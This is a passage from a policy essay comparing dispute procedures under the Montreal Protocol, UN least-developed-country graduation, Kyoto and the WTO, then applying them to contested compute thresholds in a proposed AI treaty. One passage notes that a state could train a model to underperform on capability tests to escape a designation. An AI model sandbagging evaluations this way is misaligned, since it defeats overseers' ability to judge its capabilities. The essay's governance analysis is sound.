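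Most requests end more like Guinea's. In November 2025 the parties approved revisions for eleven countries, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *List of Implementation Committee recommendations*. The committee had earlier sent at least six of those countries back for more documents, so its refusals are usually provisional. This is fairer to a poorly staffed ministry than a rule like the EU's, which requires a company to submit all its rebuttal evidence with its notification.

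### Which limits apply during a request

Asking for a revision does not suspend a state's existing limits, so a state can wait several meetings for the committee's decision only if it can keep to those limits in the meantime. Mali reported HFC consumption of 1,773,126 tonnes for 2024, against a limit of 399,935. The parties invited it either to justify a higher baseline or to present a plan for returning to compliance. Mali asked for an increase of 273.5 per cent but supported the request only with signed declarations from importers, and in July 2026 the committee asked for more documents.

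Even if Mali's request were granted in full, its new limit would be about 1,494,000 tonnes (399,935 × 3.735), some 279,000 tonnes below its 2024 consumption. Mali has good reasons for its poor records, since conflict has kept its government out of parts of the country for years. But if a request suspended the limits, any state that exceeded them could gain time by disputing its baseline.

The Protocol does allow a kind of suspension on a different ground. Under Article 5, a developing country can notify the secretariat that it cannot comply because the promised money or technology has not arrived. The other parties may not then start non-compliance proceedings against it until their next meeting has decided what to do. This protects the country from punishment for someone else's failure, but the protection continues after that meeting only if the other parties agree.

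### How a country leaves the least developed list

The UN's list uses three indicators:

- income per person
- a human assets index, based on health and education
- an economic and environmental vulnerability index, which covers such things as unstable exports and exposure to disasters

The Committee for Development Policy, a group of 24 independent experts, reviews the list every three years. A country qualifies for graduation if it meets the thresholds for two of three indicators at two successive reviews. At the 2024 review, the thresholds were an income of at least $1,306 per person, a human assets score of at least 66 and a vulnerability score of no more than 32. A country whose income was at least three times the threshold could qualify on income alone.

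Requiring two reviews prevents a single good harvest or oil price spike from deciding the outcome, and gives the country time to respond. After the first review, UN bodies assess how vulnerable the country is and what it would lose by graduating. The country can comment on these assessments in writing and speak to the experts before the second review.

The experts then decide whether to recommend graduation, and they may decline even when a country meets the criteria. By 2018 Nepal had met the criteria twice, but the experts did not recommend it that year because of its economic and political difficulties. A recommendation goes to the Economic and Social Council, a UN body of 54 states, and then to the General Assembly, where all UN members vote. After the General Assembly acts, the country normally has three years to prepare. A country can be graduated without its consent, although it must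 agree before the UN first puts it on the list.

### Postponements and their reasons

Countries have often obtained more time after the General Assembly had set a date, as these examples show.

| Country | First date | Later date | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maldives | December 2007 | January 2011 | Tsunami of December 2004 |
| Samoa | December 2010 | January 2014 | Tsunami of September 2009 |
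| Vanuatu | December 2017 | December 2020 | Cyclone Pam in March 2015 |
| Solomon Islands | December 2024 | December 2027 | Pandemic and civil unrest |
| Bangladesh | November 2026 | November 2029 | Economic uncertainty, external shocks and continuing vulnerability |

The Maldives had the clearest case, because the tsunami wrecked its economy six days after the General Assembly endorsed its graduation. The figures used to justify the decision were therefore out of date.

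The longest delay was Tuvalu's, and it came before the country had a graduation date. The experts recommended in 2012 that Tuvalu should graduate, since it passed the thresholds for income and human assets. The rules require a country to pass only two of the three thresholds, so Tuvalu qualified despite missing the one for vulnerability by a wide margin. But rising seas threaten all of its low-lying islands, which have about 10,000 inhabitants. The Economic and Social Council repeatedly put off its decision, and Tuvalu was still on the list more than twelve years later. The Council was in effect giving vulnerability more weight than the formula did.

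### Bangladesh's extra three years

Bangladesh first met the criteria in 2018 and met them again in 2021. The normal three years of preparation would have ended in 2024, but the General Assembly allowed five because of the pandemic, ending on 24 November 2026. Bangladesh later asked for three more years.

Bangladesh's finance ministry announced on 2 June 2026 that the experts had supported the request. The ministry said they had also found that Bangladesh was well above the required level on all three indicators and had a very low risk of falling back. Xinhua's *Bangladesh granted 3 more years for LDC graduation* reported the postponement as settled, although the experts could only recommend it. The Economic and Social Council backed the request in July, according to BSS's *ECOSOC backs Bangladesh's request for LDC graduation extension* (2026).

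The General Assembly agreed to a three-year extension on 29 October, 26 days before Bangladesh was due to leave the list of least developed countries. The new date is 24 November 2029, according to Xinhua's *UN grants Bangladesh 3-year extension for LDC graduation* (2026). IANS's *UN extends Nepal, Bangladesh’s LDC graduation preparatory period to 2029* (2026) reports that the vote was unanimous and that Nepal received the same extension.

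Bangladesh will therefore leave five years later than it would have under the normal rules, and eleven years after it first met the criteria. It never had to show that a figure was wrong. Its exporters could lose duty-free access to the European market on graduation, and a government can reasonably want more time to prepare for that. But economic uncertainty never goes away, unlike a tsunami, which is a single event whose damage people can measure and repair. If uncertainty is enough to justify three more years in 2026, Bangladesh could make much the same argument in 2029.

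### Why UN graduation took longer

Challenges have delayed graduation from the UN list much longer than they have delayed duties under the Montreal Protocol. The Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years from the start, but disputing a baseline does not extend that period. Armenia has had to observe its old limits while waiting more than two years for a decision. In the 1990s a country without data could keep provisional status for a few years at most. A successful plea to the UN has typically delayed graduation by three years, and Tuvalu has gained more than twelve.

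Much of the difference comes from what happens if nobody decides. If the Implementation Committee postpones a baseline request, the old baseline stays in force, to the disadvantage of the state that asked, whereas a country keeps its benefits if the Economic and Social Council postpones its graduation. Once the General Assembly has fixed a graduation date, however, the country leaves the list on that day unless the Assembly acts again. Bangladesh therefore had to win a vote before 24 November, and its postponement, unlike Tuvalu's, has an end date.

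The kinds of argument a process permits also affect how easily a dispute can be settled. Past imports can be checked against records, even if those are hard to find, and the dispute ends once the parties have corrected the figure. A claim that a country is not ready is a forecast, so documents cannot settle it. The UN is right to hear such claims, because three indicators cannot capture everything that makes a small economy fragile. It could limit them better by requiring a country to name the specific harm it expects and say what it will do about it during the extra time.

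Leaving the decision to independent experts would not have shortened Bangladesh's delay, since the experts themselves recommended it. They had little reason to refuse, because an extension helps the country that asks and does very little harm to any other state, except those that sell the same goods to Europe.

The incentives would be only partly similar under an AI treaty. A state about to enter a stricter tier would want to delay, as Bangladesh did, but its aim would be to avoid new duties such as inspections rather than to keep tariff preferences and aid. Some governments also welcome graduation as proof of their success, whereas few would welcome inspections. The greatest difference is that three more years of uninspected AI development might endanger other countries, which extending preferential access for Bangladeshi shirts does not. The other parties to an AI treaty would therefore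 have a much stronger reason to object to a delay. But they might find it harder to refuse one, because a state with enough computing capacity to reach the stricter tier would usually be more powerful than Tuvalu or Nepal.

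## Deadlines and blocked appeals in treaty dispute bodies

Bangladesh could ask for three more years because graduation from the UN's list depends on a political vote. A treaty can instead send disputes to a specialised body with fixed deadlines. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions, did this, and its enforcement body ruled within four months in each of its first three cases. The World Trade Organization (WTO) also set deadlines, but since December 2019 a state that loses a case there has often been able to delay the result indefinitely.

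### How Kyoto checked a state's emissions

The Protocol gave each industrialised country an "assigned amount", the total it could emit from 2008 to 2012. A country that expected to exceed its amount could buy permits from other countries or from projects that cut emissions abroad. This trade needed reliable figures, because a country that undercounted its emissions could sell permits it needed to cover them.

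Under the Kyoto Protocol, teams of outside experts reviewed each country's inventory, its yearly account of emissions. If a team found a figure missing or badly calculated, it first asked the country to correct it. If the country did not, the team could substitute its own estimate, which had to be cautious so that no country gained from poor data. A country that rejected the estimate could take the disagreement to the enforcement branch of the Protocol's Compliance Committee. The compliance rules published by UNFCCC, the secretariat of the UN climate convention, gave the branch twelve weeks to decide. Armenia, by comparison, has waited more than two years for a decision on its baseline under the Montreal Protocol.

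The branch had ten members, who needed legal experience and served as individuals rather than government representatives. If they could not reach consensus, a decision needed three quarters of the votes, according to UNFCCC (2005). It also needed a majority of the members from industrialised countries and a majority of the rest, so neither group could outvote the other.

The branch also decided whether a country met the conditions for trading permits, such as having a sound national system for compiling its inventory. These cases usually began with a "question of implementation" in an expert team's report, though any state could raise one about another. If a country failed a condition, the branch had to suspend it from trading.

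### The deadlines in weeks

Disputes about trading followed an expedited procedure, and most others followed the ordinary one.

| Step | Ordinary procedure | Expedited procedure |
|---|---|---|
| The branch decides whether to take up the question | 3 weeks from receiving it | 2 weeks |
| The state sends a written submission | 10 weeks from notice that the case will proceed | 4 weeks |
| The state asks for a hearing | 10 weeks from the same notice | 2 weeks |
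| The branch holds the hearing | 4 weeks from the request or submission, whichever is later | 2 weeks |
| The branch adopts a preliminary finding or drops the case | 4 weeks from the submission or hearing, or 14 weeks from the notice if the state sends nothing, whichever is latest | 6 weeks from the notice or 2 weeks from the hearing, whichever is shorter |
| The state responds to the finding | 10 weeks | 4 weeks |
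| The branch adopts its final decision | 4 weeks from the response | 2 weeks |

If everyone used all the time available, an ordinary case with a hearing would take 35 weeks and an expedited one 14, not counting the days needed to send notices. The branch could extend the ordinary deadlines if a case required it.

If a state did not respond to the preliminary finding, the branch had to confirm it at once, so a state could not gain time by staying silent. The branch also had a reason to hurry. Under the separate rules on trading, a state became eligible to trade 16 months after filing its first report unless the branch had ruled against it, so a late decision would have let a state with unreliable figures start selling permits.

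### How Greece regained the right to trade

Greece was the first country the branch suspended. An expert team had doubts about Greece's national system, including its staff's competence and ability to do the work on time. The Compliance Committee received the question on 31 December 2007. The branch held a hearing in early March and issued its final decision on 17 April 2008, fifteen and a half weeks after the case began, according to UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2008).

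The branch consulted four experts on national systems, two of whom had been on the team that reviewed Greece's report (UNFCCC 2008). Those two knew the case well but were unlikely to conclude that their own team had been wrong. A state contesting a review team's finding would have more reason to trust experts who had not helped make it.

Greece got its eligibility back by repairing the system. It handed the technical work to a new team, arranged cover for staff who left and set up an archive in its environment ministry. Experts visited and reported on 17 October that the new system was fully operational. Ten days later, Greece asked the branch to end the suspension, and the branch agreed on 13 November, as UNFCCC's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2008) sets out. The suspension lasted 30 weeks, including the less than three weeks the branch took to decide on the request.

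Romania went through a similar process over its national system. The branch issued its final decision in August 2011 and decided on reinstatement in July 2012, according to The Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Romania under the Kyoto Protocol*.

### Which decisions a state could appeal

A state could appeal only against a decision "relating to" Article 3(1) of the Protocol, which required it to keep its emissions within its assigned amount. It also had to claim that the branch had denied it due process, meaning a fair procedure. It had 45 days to appeal to the annual meeting of all the Protocol's parties.

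The meeting could override the decision by a three-quarters majority of the parties present and voting, but it then had to send the case back to the branch rather than decide it itself. The decision stood while the appeal was pending.

It was unclear how closely a decision had to relate to Article 3(1) for a state to appeal against it. UNFCCC's *Procedural requirements and the scope and content of applicable law* (2011) sets out two readings. Under the narrow reading, a state could appeal only against a ruling that it had emitted too much, which the branch was not expected to make before 2015. The broad reading also allowed appeals against a suspension from trading, because a country that cannot buy permits may be unable to meet its limit.

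The paper also points out that the parties only had to "consider" an appeal at their next meeting and could put off deciding it. Since they met once a year, each postponement would leave the appealing state under the contested decision for another year.

### Croatia's case

Croatia's dispute arose from its 1990 emissions figure, which the Protocol used to calculate its limit. Croatia was then part of Yugoslavia, and some of the power stations that supplied it were in other Yugoslav republics, so their emissions were not counted in that figure. In 2006 the parties to the UN climate convention, the Protocol's parent treaty, allowed Croatia to add 3.5 million tonnes to its 1990 level of 31.7 million.

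Croatia used the higher level to calculate its assigned amount under the Protocol, but the expert team did not accept the addition. Croatia's limit was 95 per cent of its base level for each of five years, so the extra 3.5 million tonnes were worth

5 × 0.95 × 3.5 ≈ 16.6 million tonnes

The experts had calculated an assigned amount of about 148.8 million tonnes, and Croatia's method would have raised it by 11 per cent.

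The Compliance Committee received the question on 27 August 2009. The branch adopted its preliminary finding against Croatia on 13 October, Croatia responded on 12 November, and the branch confirmed the finding on 26 November, thirteen weeks after the committee received the question. The branch immediately suspended Croatia from trading and told it to submit a plan for returning to compliance.

The branch reasoned that the convention and the Protocol had separate decision-making bodies, even though all the Protocol's parties also belonged to the convention. The Protocol let some countries use a different base year but had no provision for adding tonnes. The branch said it had no power to take account of the break-up of Yugoslavia and suggested that Croatia raise this with the Protocol's parties.

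Croatia appealed on 14 January 2010, one day before the deadline (UNFCCC, *Appeal by Croatia against a final decision of the enforcement branch*, 2010). It mainly complained of unequal treatment. In 1998 the convention's parties had allowed Slovenia, another former Yugoslav republic, to use 1986 as its base year, and according to Croatia the experts had applied this to Slovenia's Kyoto limit without seeking further approval. The branch had noted that Slovenia received a different base year, not extra tonnes, but had also said it had no mandate to decide whether the expert reviews treated countries equally.

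Two other complaints fitted the due-process ground better. Croatia said the branch had relied on a remark by the EU's delegation at the 2006 meeting without explaining its significance or letting Croatia respond. It also said that an alternate member of the branch who helped prepare the preliminary finding had belonged to that delegation. He did not take part in the final decision, but that decision confirmed the preliminary finding in full.

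The parties discussed the appeal in December 2010 but could not agree how to handle it, because no state had appealed before. They asked the secretariat for the paper on the appeal rules and postponed the matter for a year. Croatia withdrew its appeal on 4 August 2011, nearly 19 months after filing it. In December it accepted the experts' figures, and on 8 February 2012 the branch restored its eligibility, according to UNFCCC's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2012).

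Croatia had been suspended for more than 26 months, and nobody had ruled on its complaints about the procedure. The appeal stage therefore worked far less well than the branch's own procedure. A state with a good case would have fared no better, because the parties had no deadline for deciding appeals and the suspension continued until they decided.

### How the WTO made its rulings hard to block

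At the WTO, a panel of trade experts first hears a complaint that one member has broken the rules. The panel's report binds the parties once the Dispute Settlement Body, in which all members sit, adopts it. Under the previous trading system, the losing state could block adoption by objecting. Since 1995 adoption has been practically automatic, because the members must adopt a report unless all of them, including the winner, agree not to.

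To balance this, the WTO's founders let either side appeal on points of law to a standing Appellate Body. Three of its seven members heard each case and were supposed to decide it within 90 days. The Dispute Settlement Body could not adopt a panel's report until the appeal was over, but a 90-day delay would have done little harm.

The Appellate Body was vulnerable because every WTO member had to accept each new appointment. Its members served four-year terms, and from 2017 the United States refused to accept successors. By 11 December 2019 the body had one member left and needed three to hear a case. That member's term ended in November 2020.

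Japan's trade ministry, METI, lists American complaints that the Appellate Body ignored its 90-day deadline, let judges finish cases after their terms had ended and treated its own rulings as precedents. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitration in the WTO* (2020) adds the complaint that nothing could stop the adoption of a bad ruling. That complaint has some substance, because a WTO member that thought the judges had misread the agreements could neither block the ruling nor realistically get every other member to amend the text. Refusing appointments was one of the few ways a single member could put pressure on the judges, but it also took appeals away from everyone else.

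On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members to start filling the Appellate Body's vacancies, and the United States blocked the proposal for the 102nd time, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States repeated that the Appellate Body had created new rights and obligations, and said it had listed 56 examples the month before. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to remain inoperative for years.

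### Appeals into the void

The WTO's Appellate Body has stopped working, but states can still appeal to it, and an appeal still prevents a panel's ruling from being adopted. A state that loses before a panel can therefore block the ruling by appealing, which trade lawyers call an appeal "into the void". The ruling never becomes binding, so the winner cannot get the WTO's permission to retaliate.

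In 2020 a WTO panel ruled against American tariffs on Chinese goods. The United States appealed and told the other members that they could not adopt the report that day. It also said it would file its arguments once adjudicators were available to hear them (WITA's *WTO Dispute Settlement Meeting* reproduces the statement), and it has not had to file them since.

At the end of 2022, appeals in 25 disputes were pending, according to the WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023). By April 2025, the WTO had counted 32 panel rulings appealed to the non-functioning Appellate Body, which is the most recent published total, according to the encyclopaedia article *Appellate Body*. At least one more appeal followed in February 2026, when the United States appealed a ruling on its clean-energy tax credits while again blocking appointments to the body, according to *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that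 it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026).

Brazil could soon face the same problem. On 24 November it asked for a panel on additional American duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent on its products, and the United States refused. Under WTO rules a member can refuse only the first request, so Brazil can get its panel at a later meeting. But if Brazil wins, the United States can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

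Such an appeal suspends the ruling indefinitely and requires very little of the losing government, which may not even have to write a brief. The government may still face diplomatic consequences, or retaliation outside the WTO's rules.

### The interim arbitration arrangement

In 2020 the EU and 15 other WTO members set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement to preserve appeals among themselves. The WTO's rules have always allowed members to settle a dispute by arbitration if both sides agree, and the participants agreed in advance to use arbitration for appeals. Three arbitrators from a pool of ten that the participants chose hear each case and should decide within 90 days. The award binds both sides without adoption, so no other member can delay or block it.

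By March 2026, the arrangement had 34 participants, counting the EU as one, according to the WTO's *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026). They include China, Japan, Brazil and the United Kingdom, but not the United States or India. If the EU's 27 countries are counted separately, the total is 61 of the WTO's 166 members. The European Commission's *Multilateral trading order strengthened as UK joins interim appeals system* (2025) put the participants' share of world trade at 57.6 per cent in June 2025, before the latest members joined.

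The arrangement has produced few awards. In December 2022, arbitrators largely upheld a ruling against Colombia's duties on frozen fries from three EU countries, 76 days after Colombia appealed. *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)* (Pauwelyn, 2023) describes the innovations behind this first case. In the second award, which the law firm Aceris Law discusses, arbitrators took 90 days and ruled largely for the EU in a patent dispute with China in July 2025.

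Both cases finished on time, which suggests that the 90-day limit was realistic for at least some appeals. The small number of awards is weak evidence against the arrangement, because participants that know they cannot block a panel's ruling by appealing into the void have more reason to settle or accept the ruling.

States outside the arrangement can also agree to arbitrate a single case, as Türkiye did with the EU in a dispute about medicines. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* examines this case and the one on frozen fries. If only one side participates in the arrangement and there is no separate agreement, the loser can still appeal into the void. The arrangement works for states that want binding rulings, but the United States has had no reason to give up its ability to block them.

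### What happens when nobody decides

A deadline works only if someone is there to meet it and missing it has consequences. Even before 2019, the Appellate Body faced no consequences for missing its 90-day limit. The losing state kept its contested measure for longer, and the United States could only complain. After December 2019, there was also no functioning body to meet the deadline.

Kyoto's enforcement branch met both conditions, because it had members and each side had something to lose by being late. But governments elected those members and the branch needed three quarters of them present to rule, so it too could have been blocked if enough seats had stayed empty. Its members served fixed terms as individuals, but that was no clear safeguard, because Appellate Body members did too.

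Croatia's appeal and the appeals into the void had the same defect, that nobody had to decide them, but the outcomes when nobody did were opposite. Croatia remained suspended, so it gained nothing from the delay and eventually gave up. A state that appeals into the void keeps its tariff or subsidy, so it has every reason to wait.

The WTO's founders could have let a panel's ruling take effect if the Appellate Body did not decide within 90 days. The United States could still have left the Appellate Body without judges, but losing states would have had to comply with the panels' rulings. In October 2026, WTO members discussed a more radical version, in which panel reports would be final. Under either version, a bad panel ruling would bind a state without review. Croatia's experience shows how long a state can wait when a ruling stands and nobody hears the appeal. Automatically appointing a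 replacement judge when a seat falls vacant would protect both sides better than a default outcome alone.

### Canada's withdrawal from Kyoto

One could object that the speed of Kyoto's rulings mattered little, because a state that disliked a ruling could leave on a year's notice. Canada gave notice in December 2011, when its emissions were far above its limit. Its government said that buying enough permits to comply would cost about C$14 billion. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, two weeks before the limit's five-year period ended.

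But the branch had considered Canada's case only once, in 2008, over the electronic registry that records a country's permits. It received the question in April, held a hearing on 14 June and closed the case the next day without finding a breach, so Canada was not reacting to an adverse ruling.

Canada left before the branch could rule on its emissions. The branch had to wait because countries had extra time after 2012 to buy permits, and experts then had to review the final year's figures. The main penalty would have come later still, as a deduction of 1.3 tonnes from a country's next assigned amount for every tonne of excess. That meant little to a country that refused to accept another limit. Canada's exit is therefore evidence against Kyoto's slow checks on emissions, but much weaker evidence about its quick decisions on trading.

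Greece, Croatia and Romania all stayed in the Protocol after the branch ruled against them. They regained their right to trade by repairing a national system or accepting a figure, which leaving would not have achieved. They also had unusual reasons to stay, since Greece and Romania belonged to the EU, which supported the Protocol, and Croatia was about to join the EU. The branch never suspended a great power, so its record is no evidence of how one would have reacted.

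The notice period also limited what a state could gain by leaving. If a state had given notice on the day its case began, even an ordinary case of 35 weeks would have ended about four months before the withdrawal took effect. The branch could have ruled while the state was still bound, but it could not have enforced the ruling for long.

WTO members can leave on six months' notice, but they would lose their trading rights. A government that appeals a ruling to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case, keeps those rights and its contested measure, so it has much less reason to leave than Canada had.

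## What a state could contest under an AI treaty, before whom and with what proof

The most detailed public draft of an AI treaty would let the United States and China decide disputes about whether states are complying, including about their own conduct. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published the draft in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs above 10²² FLOP. States would also have to keep any chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a declared and monitored facility.

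These thresholds apply to training runs and chips, so a state could dispute whether a cluster crosses one. The draft gives the United States and China special powers but does not sort states into tiers by computing capacity, so a state would have no tier to contest.

### What the drafts provide for disputes

Under the MIRI draft, any state can raise a concern about another, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the complaining state can go to the Executive Council, whose first two members are the United States and China. The Council can order extra monitoring, make a state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. Members of the Montreal Protocol's committee withdraw from their own cases, but the draft does not require Council members to do so. Because the Council decides by consensus, a member such as China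 could block a ruling against itself.

The draft does not say who has the burden of proof, and it provides no appeal. Its only guidance on the standard of proof is the word "credible". Credible information is enough to request an inspection of a suspected site, and credible evidence is enough for other states to sabotage or bomb a data centre as a last resort, if the attack is necessary and proportionate. This standard suits inspections, but it seems much too weak to justify an airstrike.

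The draft also requires the other states to presume that a developer that exceeds the training limits without authorisation aims to create superintelligence. A state can ask for an exemption in advance, but the draft gives it no express way to rebut the presumption afterwards by showing that the training run had a different purpose.

An older draft, *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), leaves even more open. It would regulate AI systems above 10²¹ FLOP and ban those above 10²⁴. States in a dispute would consult each other and settle it by negotiation or any other peaceful means they chose. No one would have to rule on the dispute, so a state that benefited from it could prolong it.

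Neither draft is meant to be ready for signature. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the institute's text as one example of a possible agreement, and the drafters wrote in an earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, that they were not well versed in international law. Other proposals focus on institutions. A post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog argues that a treaty should give the world AI organisation China proposed in 2025 the power to monitor compliance.

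Suppose a treaty has two tiers. A state enters the stricter tier when the data centres on its territory have more computing capacity than one million H100 chips, and it must then admit inspectors and license large training runs. The state could contest the figure, the category, the inference or the rule.

### Chips counted twice, idle or foreign-owned

The treaty's secretariat might count 1,150,000 H100 chips in one state. The state might reply that 200,000 of them moved between data centres and appear in the register at both, so the total is 950,000. The treaty should allow this kind of challenge, because such mistakes are easy to make and to correct. Under the MIRI draft, states would update their registers at least every 90 days, and a chip that changed owners between updates could easily appear twice.

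A technical panel whose members did not work on the original count should hear the dispute. It could settle the dispute by sampling the register. To reach the lower tier, the state needs at least 150,000 of the 1,150,000 entries, or 13 per cent, to be duplicates. Inspectors draw 1,000 entries at random and look for each chip. They find that 174 have moved to the other data centre, where the register already lists them. The estimated share of duplicates is 17.4 per cent, with a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. Even the low end of that range, 15 per cent, would mean about 173,000 duplicates and a total of 977,000 chips.

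However, a sample of the register cannot reveal chips that the state never registered. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, checks whether a state's declarations are complete as well as correct. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) draws on this distinction for AI. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find.

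The burden of proof should therefore be split. The state has the records of its registered chips, so it should have to prove any claim that some are duplicates. But it cannot prove that it has no hidden data centre, so whoever alleges one should have to produce evidence.

Idle chips should count toward the threshold, because it measures what a state could do and an owner can switch them on again. The MIRI draft goes further and treats even broken chips as working until the treaty's technical body certifies their destruction. This is hard on a state that holds many broken chips, but the state can have them excluded by destroying them under supervision.

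Foreign ownership is more difficult. The MIRI draft makes each state responsible for the chips within its jurisdiction, whoever owns them, which makes sense because the host government can let inspectors in or cut off the power. But in a treaty with tiers, a rich state could place three million chips in four small countries, 750,000 in each, without pushing any of them over the threshold. The treaty could prevent this by also counting the chips that a state's companies control abroad. Some chips would then intentionally count towards two states' totals, and neither state should be able to contest the double counting as an error.

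### Civilian and scientific computers

Neither draft would exempt a computer because of who owns it, even if a state that accepted the count argued that 300,000 of its chips belong to universities and its weather service, and that the treaty is about AI. The MIRI draft lists every supercomputer as a cluster that needs monitoring, and Miotti and Wasil's draft covers both civilian and military systems. A promise about a computer's purpose should not be enough to exempt it, because a computer that forecasts the weather this week could train an AI model next week.

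A physical limit on what the computer can do is better evidence. Weather simulations often need numbers with many digits, whereas AI training mostly uses shorter ones that chips can process much faster. The MIRI draft would let the technical body restrict the precision at which chips operate, to separate AI from other work. If a weather service disabled the fast, low-precision modes on its chips and inspectors could check that they stayed disabled, the state would have a good case for leaving those chips out of the count.

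The draft also allows exemptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. The head of the technical body decides which activities are safe enough, and the United States or China can veto the decision. A veto is reasonable for a new exemption, because the exemption changes what the states agreed to. It is less suitable for deciding whether a particular hospital's computer falls under an existing exemption, because a rival state could use it for unrelated reasons.

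Arbitrators or a court should make that second kind of decision, after the technical panel has established what the computer can do. Their interpretation would apply to similar computers everywhere, so other states should be able to submit their views.

### Compute without the feared capability

A state could have 1,150,000 chips but no laboratory able to train an advanced model, because foreign companies use all the chips to run existing chatbots. It could then argue that its computing capacity does not give it the capability the treaty is meant to control.

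The argument may be true today and false soon afterwards. The government could hire researchers or take over the chips. Training also becomes more efficient: according to Scher and colleagues, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold a year. If a dangerous model now requires *k* times as much compute as the state could devote to training, the state could train one after

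ln *k* / ln 3 years

without buying a single chip. For *k* = 5, that is about a year and a half. A rebuttal would therefore have to expire quickly, and the state would have to prove its case again and again.

Rebuttal makes more sense for a finished model, because a panel can test it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports an argument by the researcher Righetti that a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Passing a biology quiz, for instance, does not show whether a model could help an amateur make a weapon. This argument favours a developer whose model does badly. But the review also notes that small changes to a test's wording can alter the result considerably, and that Britain's AI Security Institute does not think such tests can certify a model as safe.

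A state trying to rebut a designation wants its model to do badly on capability tests, and could train it to underperform. The panel's own experts would therefore have to run the tests, and they would need the right to give the model tools and train it further.

A treaty should let a state rebut the presumption for a finished model but not for the state's own tier. A state's tier depends partly on what its government might do in future, which no test can settle. This rule is somewhat unfair to a state that only hosts chatbots, but inspections there would be simple, and the treaty could make them less frequent after several years without a problem.

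The panel should answer a narrow question. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers asking an expert council for the overall likelihood of a catastrophe. He expects governments to disagree with the answer, because they may be more or less cautious than the experts or may worry more about unemployment than about AI escaping human control. Governments have less to disagree about if the panel only has to say whether a model can break into a certain kind of computer network.

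### Can a state attack a threshold it accepted?

An AI treaty should generally not let a member state ask a court to strike down the treaty's threshold. It was fair to let Amazon challenge the Digital Services Act's threshold in court because Amazon never agreed to the Act. A state that joins a treaty has accepted its threshold, often in return for something else. If a court could later strike the threshold down at that state's request, the state would escape its obligation while keeping what it got in return.

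General treaty law offers only a narrow way out. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, lets a state withdraw because of a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. The original circumstances must have been an essential reason for the state's consent, and the change must radically transform its remaining obligations. Finke suggests that one likely case is a non-member gaining a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the treaty's members. An outdated threshold would probably not qualify, because drafters already expect thresholds to become outdated. Even if it did, Article 62 would only let the state leave the treaty, not move to a lower tier.

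Regular reviews deal with outdated thresholds better. Miotti and Wasil would hold one at least once a year, while the MIRI draft calls a review conference every three years. If training kept getting three times as efficient each year, a model of the same capability would need only one twenty-seventh of the compute by the time of the first conference. The MIRI draft would restrict research that makes training more efficient, and it allows thresholds to be changed between conferences. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately for 30 days, or longer if the Executive Council approves.

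The Council's power to change the limit calls for an exception. Most member states would have no vote on the Council, so a state that had accepted a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could be bound by one of 10²³. It should be able to argue that the change exceeded the Council's powers under the treaty or broke the required procedure. Arbitrators or a court could decide this from the treaty's text and the Council's records, and would need hardly any secret evidence. If the state won, the old limit should apply again to every member state.

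A state that still objects can leave. Under the MIRI draft, it must give 12 months' notice and first remove or disable its chip clusters. Finke recommends four months, about the time the fastest large data centre took to build, so that members can respond if an outsider builds one. The shorter period would also make it easier for a state to escape a ruling it disliked.

### Three standards of proof, one dispute

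The table applies three standards of proof to the state that says 200,000 of its chips appear twice. Depending on the standard, the state would have to raise a mere doubt about the count, show that it is more likely than not below the threshold, or show this with the "high degree of plausibility" that the General Court required of ByteDance in order to stay in the lower tier. The court did not express its standard as a percentage. The table assumes that the three standards require a probability of at least 20 per cent, more than 50 per cent and at least 80 per cent. The probabilities in the second column are also invented.

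| Evidence | Chance that the state is below the threshold | Mere doubt | More likely than not | High plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minister's statement and an order to move the chips | 30% | Lower tier | Stricter tier | Stricter tier |
| The same, plus the carrier's shipping papers | 65% | Lower tier | Lower tier | Stricter tier |
| The same, plus the inspectors' sample | 95% | Lower tier | Lower tier | Lower tier |

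Mere doubt should be enough to get an inspection but not to stay in the lower tier, because any government can produce a statement and an order. Inspectors could then take the sample, and the probability would likely rise well above 80 per cent or fall well below 50, so the choice between the two higher standards would no longer matter.

When better evidence is unavailable, the panel can use the same calculation as a judge deciding on interim relief. It should lift the stricter duties only if the probability that the state is right exceeds *D* / (*W* + *D*), where *W* is now the harm of wrongly applying those duties and *D* is the harm of wrongly lifting them.

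For a disputed count near the threshold, *D* is small. A state with 1,010,000 chips is hardly more dangerous than one with 990,000, so "more likely than not" is a reasonable standard. Clearing a dangerous model could be much worse than supervising a harmless one. If the first error is four times as harmful, the panel should require an 80 per cent (4/5) probability that the model is harmless, the figure assumed for high plausibility. One treaty could therefore use a low standard for opening an inspection, a middle one for correcting a count and a high one for exempting a model.

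### When a state refuses to show its evidence

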